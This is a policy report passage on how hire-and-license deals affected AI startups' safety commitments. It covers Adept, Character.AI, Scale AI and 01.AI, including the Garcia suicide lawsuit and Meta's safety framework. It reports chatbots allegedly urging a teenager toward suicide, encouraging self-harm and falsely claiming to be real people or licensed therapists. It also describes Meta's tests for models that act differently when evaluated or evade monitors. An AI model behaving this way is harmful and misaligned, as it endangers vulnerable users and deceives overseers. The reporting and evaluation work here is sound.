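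The gain is real only if Amazon applies its commitments to the agents the team builds. It also has to be weighed against the hire's effect on the pace of development, since Adept was struggling to fund its research and Prasad wanted to use Adept's work to build agents faster. A company that has signed safety commitments can still increase the overall risk by bringing a new technology to many more people. The hire didn't extend the commitments to the 20 or so employees who stayed at Adept, which still hadn't signed them and planned to keep selling agents.

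Most of the founders also did not stay under Amazon's commitments for long. Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving. With his departure, four of the five founders who had joined Amazon were gone.

| Co-founder | Time at Amazon | Position in February 2026 | Employer signed White House and Seoul commitments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Luan | Less than two years | Leaving for an unnamed project | Unknown |
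| Augustus Odena | About a year | Meta | Both |
| Maxwell Nye | About a year | Meta | Both |
| Erich Elsen | Four months | Databricks | Neither |
| Kelsey Szot | Still there | Amazon | Both |

Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) reported that Prasad would also leave, at the end of 2025, and that Peter DeSantis, a longtime executive in Amazon's cloud business, would lead the company's AI model development. Some of Adept's technical knowledge remained at Amazon because Bryan Silverthorn, who had also come from the startup, was still leading research on training agents.

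Luan's departure did not change how far Amazon's commitments apply to Nova Act. He said he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities. If he does that at a new startup, the startup will have no safety commitments until it makes its own.

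## Character.AI and Google

Character.AI made most of its public safety promises under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, after Google hired its founders in August 2024. The death behind the best-known lawsuit happened five months before that deal, so the deal can't have caused it. The promises became less reliable two years later, when Disney hired about three-quarters of the staff and Character.AI went bankrupt.

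### The founders return to Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model built for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused on safety and fairness grounds, according to allegations summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). They left Google that November and founded Character Technologies. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or roles that users write.

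Google remained a supplier and a potential shareholder. From May 2023 it provided the startup with computing power in exchange for a convertible note, a debt that can turn into shares.

Character.AI and Google announced their deal on 2 August 2024. Google got a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model technology, and both Character.AI founders returned to Google (Cai, 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). The price is usually given as $2.7 billion, including in PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). An anonymous source told The Edge Malaysia (2024) that investors would sell their shares at a company valuation of $2.5 billion. The company had been valued at $1 billion in 2023. It is unclear how much of Google's money stayed in the company to fund work such as safety.

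A much smaller share of the staff left than at Inflection or Adept. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reported that some of the research team followed the founders but most employees stayed to work on the product. Dominic Perella, the company's general counsel, became interim chief executive. Karandeep Anand, who had worked at Microsoft and Meta, took over in June 2025 and led a team of about 70, according to *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears* (Duffy, 2025).

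The remaining company also moved away from training its own large models. It said it would use either its own models or outside ones, and would put more resources into post-training (CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* quotes the announcement). Character.AI therefore meant to keep doing post-training, the work that most affects how a chatbot treats its users. Inflection had lost that work to Microsoft.

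### Few promises before the deal

Character.AI had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. It gave users a disclaimer that everything characters say is made up, which was closer to a product label than a safety commitment. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over.

The rest of the product worked against the label. Character.AI marketed its chatbots as "AI that feels alive", according to the Australian eSafety Commissioner's online safety guide. According to the allegations in the Florida case, the chatbots stuttered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were real people when users asked.

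Some safety work apparently began before the founders left. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) reports that in October 2024 the company said it had invested significantly in trust and safety over the previous six months. That period began around April, about four months before the deal. The claim needs some caution because the company was describing its own efforts just after a lawsuit.

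Character.AI also backed the Inspired Internet Pledge, a public promise about children's wellbeing online. The announcement, the Digital Wellness Lab's *Character.AI announce their support of The Inspired Internet Pledge*, is undated, so the company may have joined before or after the deal. Its language about following the science so that children can grow up healthy is too general to check.

### Promises made under pressure

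Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide, sued Character.AI in October 2024. Two more families sued that December. Over the following year, the company announced safeguards much more specific than any it had offered before.

| Announced | Promise | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A pop-up with a crisis line when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and stricter filtering for minors | In place, but Kentucky cites harmful chats from 2025 |
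| Late 2024 | A separate model for under-18s, a notice after an hour's use and clearer disclaimers | Model in use by July 2025, with the same doubts about harmful chats |
| By July 2025 | An optional weekly email to parents about a teenager's activity | Introduced, effect unknown |
| 29 October 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November, and a two-hour daily limit until then | Took effect, with doubts about enforcement |
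| 29 October 2025 | Checks on users' ages | Unclear how well they work |
| 29 October 2025 | An independent, company-funded AI Safety Lab | Unclear whether it ever began work |

Character.AI's first measures were mostly meant to filter conversations. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes a pop-up that appears when the system detects certain keywords. In a later post, "The Next Chapter", the company promised a model for minors but gave no firm timeline, as Futurism pointed out. It then retrained a model for teenagers. It also stopped minors from editing chatbots' replies, a feature that had let users add material the filters might block (*Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*).

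The ban on open-ended chat was a bigger step because it removed the product's main feature for teenagers. Fortune (2025) reported that they would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with characters. According to The Record, the company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If open-ended chat can harm teenagers even with perfect filters, the 2024 safeguards could not have fully protected them.

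Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify minors. The company planned to combine its own methods with tools from Persona, an identity verification firm. While the ban was still in preparation, Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, reported that users entered their own date of birth and nobody verified it, so a child could easily give a false one. Teenagers whom the system mistakes for adults don't get the protection of the model reserved for teenagers.

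Outside groups remained critical after the teen model arrived. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, concluded that companion chatbots pose unacceptable risks to children and that nobody under 18 should use them. That conclusion covers the whole category, so it can't show how much any one of Character.AI's safeguards helped. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, wrote in late 2025 that research by Common Sense Media, the Heat Initiative and its own campaigning arm had confirmed "alarming risks" on Character.AI. ParentsTogether welcomed the ban but found the plans for enforcing it unclear.

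The known problem of chatbots claiming to be licensed professionals also persisted through several rounds of changes. Sewell had talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed therapist. In July 2025, nine months after his mother sued, Duffy found a character named "Therapist" that still claimed a licence, although it now carried a disclaimer that it wasn't a real person or a licensed professional. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company, alleging that a chatbot had claimed to be a psychiatrist and supplied a fake state licence number.

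K-12 Dive reported that Character.AI would launch and fund the AI Safety Lab, a nonprofit that would work on safety in AI entertainment. This should be the easiest promise to check, since a nonprofit needs a name, staff and money. A year after making the commitment, the company filed for bankruptcy while losing $8 million to $9 million a month. A lab that depended on its funding would have been an obvious thing to cut.

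### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. His mother alleged that he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and he felt he had fallen in love with it. Several of his conversations with chatbots were romantic or sexual. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

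His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found the phone and told the chatbot he would come home to it. The chatbot urged him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but later dropped Alphabet. Her claims included defective design, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. The court had to assume that her allegations were true when it ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss, so its ruling does not establish that events happened as she described.

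In May 2025, the judge let all but one claim go ahead. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough under Florida law and wasn't directed at Garcia herself. Her reasoning on two other points could matter to many chatbot companies.

The defendants had argued that a chatbot's words are speech, which users have a right to receive under the US Constitution. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it with video games and social media without explaining what made words from a language model expressive.

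The defendants also argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product-defect claims. The judge treated it as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Her examples of design included the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms. Five months later, the company announced safeguards that included age checks, so the lawsuit and the company's voluntary promises concerned some of the same weaknesses.

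### Google's part in the case

Garcia needed to connect Google to an app it did not own or run. She relied mainly on two theories, both about what Google did before August 2024.

Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of Character.AI. Florida law holds the maker of a part liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it played a substantial role in building the part into a product, and the combination was defective and caused harm. The judge wrote that using technology similar to what Google had already published would not be enough. But Garcia had alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google contributed intellectual property and essential computing power.

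The second theory was that Google had aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge and substantial help. Garcia pointed to Google employees' research into the dangers of LaMDA to show knowledge, and to the cloud services to show help. The judge distinguished these services from those in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about whether social media companies had aided terrorists who used their platforms. Anyone could use Twitter, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character.AI's needs.

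The second theory would have been hard to prove at trial. Google may have known in 2021 that people could read too much into LaMDA's answers without knowing that another company's app was defective in 2023. The argument about computing power would also apply to almost every AI startup, since almost all of them rent specialised chips from a large cloud provider. The component theory seems stronger, because documents and engineers could have established whether Character.AI's model contained Google's work.

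In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson called the two companies "entirely separate" and denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. The companies are separately owned, but a separate company can still supply a faulty part. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Character.AI was developed in Google and spun out of it, and Google then partly brought it back through the licence and the hires.

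The licence did little to support Garcia's claim that Google had unjustly enriched itself. She argued that Google benefited from models trained on users' conversations, but the judge rejected that argument because any such benefit was indirect. The judge let the claim continue only because Garcia also alleged that Google had direct access to user data, including Sewell's.

The deal mattered more to the case against the founders, who said a Florida court had no authority over them. Garcia argued that they had dominated the company so completely that the court should treat them and the company as one. She alleged that they had formed it to get around Google's safety rules and had then gone back to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". The judge allowed her to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise their objection again after 90 days. "Shell" is a poor description of what they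 left, since the company still had about 70 employees and more than 20 million monthly users a year after they left.

### The settlement and what no court decided

Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, Texas and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

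There was no trial, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, whether Character.AI's model contained Google's technology, or whether anyone at Google knew of a danger to the app's users. The question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech also remained open.

The case did not test whether a firm that hires a startup's leaders becomes responsible for the startup's product, because Sewell died before Google made the deal. Someone harmed after August 2024 could raise that question more directly, but would have to show that Google did more than hold a licence and employ people who used to run the app.

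### State lawsuits

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026, becoming the first US state to do so, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky becomes first state to sue AI chatbot company*. The attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleged that the company broke the state's consumer protection and data protection laws. He asked for $2,000 per count and an order against further deceptive or unfair practices. The company told the Kentucky Lantern that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for minors, and that it had been talking to Coleman's office for months (*Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth*, 2026).

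Kentucky's suit is more useful than Garcia's for judging the period after the deal. The state's unredacted complaint, filed on 7 October 2026, includes examples of chats that the state says took place in 2025. In some, chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. In March 2025, a user complained to the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to kill themselves.

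If these chats are genuine, the 2024 pop-up and filters failed in serious cases. But The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that it isn't clear how the chats came about. Kentucky says at least some of the users were children but doesn't give every user's age. The examples also can't show how often such failures happened or whether they became rarer after the company introduced its safeguards.

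Pennsylvania sued over the supposed psychiatrist in May 2026. Texas investigated the company over mental health claims that the state's attorney general called misleading, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Character Technologies, Alphabet and five other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. That inquiry gathers information and does not itself establish whether a company broke the law.

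In early December 2026, Character.AI was trying to sell itself and still faced private lawsuits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

### Disney's hires and the bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The month before, Disney had hired Anand, its chief executive, as chief technology officer (TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026)). Disney hired 66 of the company's 86 employees in all, and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. It offered only $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual licence to some of the technology. This closely resembles a hire-and-license deal, though Disney hired a far larger share of the staff than Google appears to have.

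Disney's licence covers parts of Character.AI's safety systems as well as its AI technology, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026). Disney could therefore use tools that the startup built to protect its users. This doesn't mean Disney takes on the startup's promises, because a licence to use a safety system doesn't oblige Disney to use it, and the users stay with Character.AI.

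Disney also agreed to let some of its new employees help Character.AI "safely operate" the platform for a limited time, much as Microsoft's new hires had supported Inflection. This suggests that the company could no longer rely on its own staff to run the app safely.

Smirks and Pangs, a company backed by the venture fund Octave, won the bidding for Character.AI's app and business with $24.7 million in cash. An earlier version of its agreement required it to hire only one person, Character.AI's top lawyer, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The buyer could still hire moderators and safety engineers, but it had not promised to.

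State governments tried to attach conditions to the sale. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general gave notice that any sale would have to deal with the company's "outstanding regulatory, safety and privacy issues", according to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). In November a coalition of 42 objected to the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to registered minors. A year earlier, Garcia (2025) had warned the US Senate that chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

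The attorneys general could point to a promise in Character.AI's policy, which stated that the company did not sell personal information for money. But CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the same policy allowed it to disclose chats in a sale of the company. As at Adept, the privacy protection could end with a change of owner, and a user would have had to read the policy closely to learn this.

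The states relied on law to protect the app's other safeguards, arguing that nobody could transfer the platform without the protections that consumer and companion chatbot laws require (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*). Chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026). These laws would bind a new owner whether or not it adopted Character.AI's promises.

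The pressure had some effect. In December, the company announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18s to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' information would move with the platform so that they could keep using it. It is less clear whether the buyer must keep the ban on open-ended chat for minors. Leaving minors' existing accounts out of the sale doesn't stop a teenager from opening a new one under a false age.

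The sale was not final in early December. The bankruptcy judge had let the sale process continue over the states' objections but had not approved the legal releases that Disney and the former employees wanted. A hearing on the two sales was scheduled for 7 December. Geoghegan (2026) reported in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that the attorneys general and a consumer data watchdog asked on 3 December for a seven-day delay.

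### Did Google's deal weaken safety?

The dates are strong evidence that Google's deal did not make Character.AI dangerous. Sewell used the app from April 2023 to February 2024, while Shazeer and De Freitas ran the company with their original research team. The company introduced the crisis pop-up, the teen model, the emails to parents and the ban on open-ended chat after they left.

That order of events doesn't show that the deal improved safety either. Garcia sued less than three months after the deal, and the company announced the main safeguards while facing lawsuits and questions from regulators. It would probably have had to make similar changes under its founders. Their departure may have made the changes easier if they had founded the company to escape Google's safety rules, but that allegation never reached a trial.

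A more cautious criticism is that the deal slowed the repairs. The researchers who left knew the model well and would have been useful in retraining it for teenagers. Kentucky's examples and the persistent fake therapists fit this explanation, but they fit others equally well, such as a lack of money or the difficulty of policing characters that users write. The fake therapists also existed before the deal, so it is hard to blame them on the loss of staff.

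Shazeer became a vice-president at Google DeepMind and one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models, according to Futurism. The founders' new work falls under Google's own commitments, including those it made at Seoul. Those commitments don't cover Character.AI's chatbots, and because Google insists that the companies are separate, it is hard to argue that Google took on the startup's promises to teenagers.

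The deal may have done its damage more slowly, through the company's finances. Google bought out the investors and hired the founders, leaving a business that spent far more on staff and computing than it earned from subscriptions and advertising. Realtid lists the loss of the founders alongside lawsuits, investigations and high costs in its account of the collapse. If Google had invested in the company instead, Character.AI might have had more time to find a way to pay for its safeguards. But it might have failed anyway, since the lawsuits concerned a product already on the market when Google made its offer.

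## Scale AI with Meta, and 01.AI with Alibaba

Scale AI kept its safety research laboratory after Meta hired Scale's chief executive in June 2025, but the head of the laboratory went to Meta too. The researchers who remain still publish tests for AI systems, although the newest tests mostly measure how well the systems do their work. 01.AI, a Chinese startup, joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, a month after its founder confirmed that people who trained its largest models had moved to a laboratory led by Alibaba. Alibaba has not signed the Seoul commitments, but both companies had signed a similar set of Chinese commitments.

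### Scale's laboratory before the deal

Scale mainly labelled training data for developers such as Google and OpenAI, and it also tested developers' models. Much of the White House text concerns companies that release powerful models of their own, so Scale had more to contribute to the general promise to advance safety research.

It opened a laboratory for that purpose in November 2023, two months after signing. Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023) introduced the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab and named as its leader Summer Yue, who had led research at Google DeepMind on training the chatbot Bard with human feedback. Scale argued that because developers were each writing their own safety criteria, they duplicated work, produced inconsistent results and could miss risks that outsiders would have spotted. The lab would build shared benchmarks and better methods of red-teaming, starting with dangers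 such as biological materials and cyberattacks.

Scale set no deadlines or quantities for this work, so an outsider could check little more than whether the laboratory existed and published, and it did both. In February 2025 Scale AI was advertising model evaluations approved by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on testing advanced models. By April the laboratory had a new head, Julian Michael, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian Michael* (2025).

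### What Meta got from Scale

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). But Wang was to stay on Scale's board, and Meta was to buy more of Scale's data services, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale. Scale also planned to distribute proceeds from the investment, so not all of the $14.3 billion would be available to the remaining company for research.

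In a statement quoted in RTÉ's *Meta poaches 28-year-old Scale AI CEO after taking multibillion dollar stake*, Meta spoke of producing data for AI models and of Wang's work on superintelligence. A year later, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin et al., 2026) more bluntly described the investment as a way to poach Wang and the best people from SEAL. If that is right, the safety laboratory was part of the attraction for Meta.

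That is the analysts' interpretation of Meta's motives, but at least one important staff move fits it. Michael describes himself on his web page as the former head of SEAL and says he now works on AI safety, evaluation and alignment at Meta. The evidence is weaker for Inflection, where outsiders can't tell which safety staff went to Microsoft.

The deal also complicated Scale's role as a tester. Scale had always depended on AI developers for business, but now one of them owned nearly half of it, and that developer's new AI chief sat on Scale's board. Meta's shares carry no voting rights, which limits its control of Scale, but Meta still benefits if Scale does well. A rival would have good reason to hesitate before showing Scale an unreleased model. This is less of a problem for published benchmarks, because other people can run the tests and check the scores.

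### The laboratory after the deal

Nine months after the deal, Scale folded SEAL's work into a larger research group whose name, unlike SEAL's full name, does not include the word "safety". *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) presented this as an expansion, with research on business use and work for governments alongside safety.

Liu's post lists four recent projects:

| Project | What it does |
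|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | Tests whether AI agents can understand, test and reorganise real software |
| LHAW | Leaves information out of long tasks to see whether agents notice and ask for it |
| VeRO | Keeps versions of agents and records of their actions so that researchers can repeat evaluations |
| Agentic Rubrics | Scores proposed software fixes without running the code |

These projects may have some value for safety. For example, an agent that asks about an ambiguous instruction is less likely to delete the wrong files. But none of the four mainly tests whether a system would help with a weapon or deceive its users, the sort of danger Scale stressed when it founded SEAL.

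Scale has continued some safety research since its staff left. Liu writes that the company is adapting FORTRESS, a SEAL benchmark, for national and public-sector use, and that the group's recent papers include work on measuring the safety of agents. Its research areas still include overseeing and controlling AI systems. SEAL had also built tests of ability, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. OpenAI, a rival of Meta, now recommends Scale's SWE-Bench Pro for measuring coding ability, so competitors can still use the company's tests despite the deal.

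Scale has therefore probably kept its White House promise to advance safety research, though the wording is so broad that almost any active laboratory would satisfy it. Its research also survived a change of staff better than Inflection's safety promises did, because a published benchmark remains available after its creators leave, while round-the-clock monitoring needs people on duty. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, so Scale still needs people who can write harder ones.

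### Meta's safety framework

The staff who joined Meta came under its safety framework. Meta (2025) had published the first version that February, before the Seoul deadline. On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

Meta's 2026 framework covers a model if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, or if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in one of the three areas. The second test applies even if a rival has a better model. Meta's framework is therefore more likely than Microsoft's to cover the models that newly hired staff work on.

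Meta first rates a model without its safeguards. The 2026 revision changed what follows from each rating.

| Rating | Meaning in 2026 | Instruction in 2025 | Instruction in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continuing development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
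| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to one | Release | Deploy |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the change in when the rules apply. Meta used to ask mainly whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now usually asks whether it would "substantially contribute" to one, a criterion that is easier to meet.

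The consequences of a bad rating are softer, at least in their wording. Meta may continue to develop a model rated critical only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower, and should still stop if none do. But the wording now assumes that work will continue, and Meta judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Even for a critical model, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

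Meta's chief AI officer has the most power over these judgements. Mark Zuckerberg gave Wang that post in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and Wang still held it in July 2026 (Weiss (2026), *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). The chief AI officer oversees all risk testing and must give the Director of Alignment and Risk enough staff, money and computing power to do it. The two officers rate each model. Meta's rules are inconsistent about who approves a release, since one passage allows either officer to do it and another requires the chief AI officer's approval.

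Wang leads Meta's push for more powerful AI and also helps decide how dangerous its models are. The director who runs the risk assessments works under him. An internal governance function reviews the process, the board provides oversight, and employees are to have a protected way to report breaches. But none of these amounts to the safety team with a veto that Inflection had promised. One advantage of Meta's arrangement over Microsoft's is that outsiders can identify the executive responsible.

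Some of the tests resemble the work SEAL's researchers did at Scale. For loss of control, Meta first checks whether a model can do things such as:

- reliably complete software tasks that would take a skilled person two hours or more
- change its answers when it is being evaluated
- carry out a second, conflicting task without spoiling the one it was given

A model that can do any of these gets harder tests, including tests of whether it can do a senior research engineer's work or evade the systems that monitor it. Meta withholds some evaluations from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

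Meta's example pass marks are not demanding. For a model capable enough to need these tests, Meta mentions a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour. For a model that could help with biological weapons, it suggests safe responses to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% under a range of known attacks. Meta could release a model under these marks even if those attacks succeeded on more than half of the requests. These tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use. Meta calls the pass marks illustrative and says it may raise them.

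The rule for cyberattacks is more cautious. If a model solves at least 75% of the problems in any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and will not deploy it until it has completed more realistic tests.

Meta first reported results under the revised framework for its model Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risks acceptable in all three areas. The report covers the kind of dangerous-capability testing that Microsoft AI left out for MAI-Thinking-1. But Meta announced the report and the framework together on 8 April 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta set the thresholds for acceptable risk before it saw the results.

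The former Scale staff may have been responsible for these improvements, since Michael's job covers the same subjects, but the framework doesn't name its authors. Microsoft had added loss of control to its own framework two months earlier without hiring anyone in a deal with Scale, and new laws and more capable models could have led Meta to make the same changes anyway.

Meta has continued to recruit safety specialists from startups. In June 2026 it hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of Virtue AI, along with other members of their team (Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026)). Virtue AI made security tools for businesses that use AI. Hires like these may make Meta's models safer, because staff can test them before release, but may also leave fewer experts outside the large developers to examine AI systems.

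### Did 01.AI's model-training team go to Alibaba?

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded the Beijing company 01.AI to build large language models. Alibaba is one of its main investors. In early January 2025 a rumour spread online that 01.AI had sold two teams to Alibaba. One did pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, and the other ran the computing infrastructure.

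The Chinese outlet 36Kr, as summarised by TechNode (2025), reported that 01.AI had laid off its pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December, including its staff in Silicon Valley. By the end of the month, the pre-training team had offers from Tongyi, Alibaba's AI model group, and the infrastructure team had offers from Alibaba Cloud.

Lee denied on 6 January that he was selling the pre-training team, infrastructure or computing resources to Alibaba Cloud (Wu and Lu, 2025, *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team*). He gave a fuller account the next day, in an interview published in English in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*. He said 01.AI and Alibaba had set up a joint laboratory, led by Alibaba, and that some of his staff had joined it and "integrated closely with Alibaba's efforts". KrASIA attributes the December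 timetable to Lee himself, but describes reassignments instead of layoffs. When the interviewer asked whether the staff could have chosen to stay, he declined to go into details.

Wallstreetcn (2025) reported on 9 January that most of the team was being integrated into Alibaba. Lee denied a sale but confirmed that people had moved, so his denial is compatible with the reports on the main point.

This separated the staff from the startup in much the same way as a hire-and-license deal, though it was not clearly one, because neither company announced a licence or a fee. Lee said that only technology giants could afford to train very large models, and that 01.AI would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning, its 2024 model. Alibaba would train the larger ones.

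### A signature after the staff had moved

The UK government added 01.AI to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, a month after Lee's interview. Like Inflection, the company joined this list of frontier AI developers after people who trained its largest models had left. It had three days to write a safety framework before the deadline at the Paris summit, compared with almost nine months for Inflection.

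A late framework would still have been worth publishing. Nvidia signed on the same day as 01.AI and published one later that year, but METR still listed 01.AI among the companies without one in December 2025. The loss of staff may not be the reason, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the other two Chinese signatories, hadn't published frameworks either. 01.AI could also argue, as Inflection could, that it no longer built frontier models. But Lee had announced that limit before the company signed, so it already knew how little the commitments might cover.

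01.AI's signature had diplomatic value whether or not it changed anything at the company. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the 2024 summit, but only Zhipu signed. Ten days before 01.AI joined, Singer wrote that more Chinese signatures in Paris could lay the groundwork for an international consensus. MLex described the additions as a significant increase in Chinese participation, though one of them was 01.AI, which had just handed its most ambitious training to another company.

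### What Alibaba had promised

Alibaba was not among the original Seoul signatories or the companies added in 2025. But it has invested in all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI and, according to MLex, MiniMax and Zhipu. An investor does not take on the safety promises of the companies it backs, so these investments do not bind Alibaba to the Seoul commitments.

01.AI signed the Seoul commitments weeks after the reported moves to Alibaba, so the people who moved did not strictly leave a signatory and lost no coverage by going. If they had stayed until February, the commitments would have covered any frontier model they built at 01.AI, so the move did keep their later work outside the commitments.

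In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and 01.AI, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). 01.AI is listed under its legal name, Beijing Zero One Everything Technology. It is unclear whether 01.AI signed before or after it began moving staff that month, but the order matters less here because both companies made the same promises.

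AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones. Several differences matter for this team.

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | Joined February 2025 | Signed December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Not a signatory | Signed December 2024 |
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models generally |
| When to test | Before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Before each release or update |
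| Limits on risk | Thresholds, and a promise not to proceed if the company can't stay below them | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no promise to stop |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures and model limitations, with no deadline |

Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The lack of red lines matters most for the staff who went to Alibaba, because they work on very large models, where a promise to stop would be most useful. Alibaba has promised to test such models and appoint someone responsible for safety, but it has not said what test result would make it abandon one.

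The Chinese commitments are better suited to what remains of 01.AI. Even without frontier models, the company has to test its smaller ones before every release or update and tell people about their limitations. Signatories also promise to adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, and 01.AI publishes models for others to download.

The Chinese commitments may also influence both companies more than their voluntary status suggests. The research institute that announced them belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the alliance that organised them. Singer points out that earlier recommendations and a pledge from the alliance's working groups formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that ignored the new commitments might therefore be unprepared for a later law. But this history doesn't show that either company has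 done what it promised.

The joint laboratory makes responsibility harder to assign. The Seoul commitments apply to a signatory's own models, and Lee gave Alibaba the job of training very large models. He also planned to use such models as "teachers", whose outputs help train smaller models. If 01.AI did this, its products could inherit faults from a model it had not trained or tested. A safety framework could have specified what 01.AI would ask Alibaba about a teacher model before using it.

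01.AI has since launched WorldWise, a platform that helps businesses use models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones. 01.AI is the only one of the three companies on the Seoul list, and the one that has said it will leave the largest models to others.

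## How governments and researchers track signatories that lose their staff

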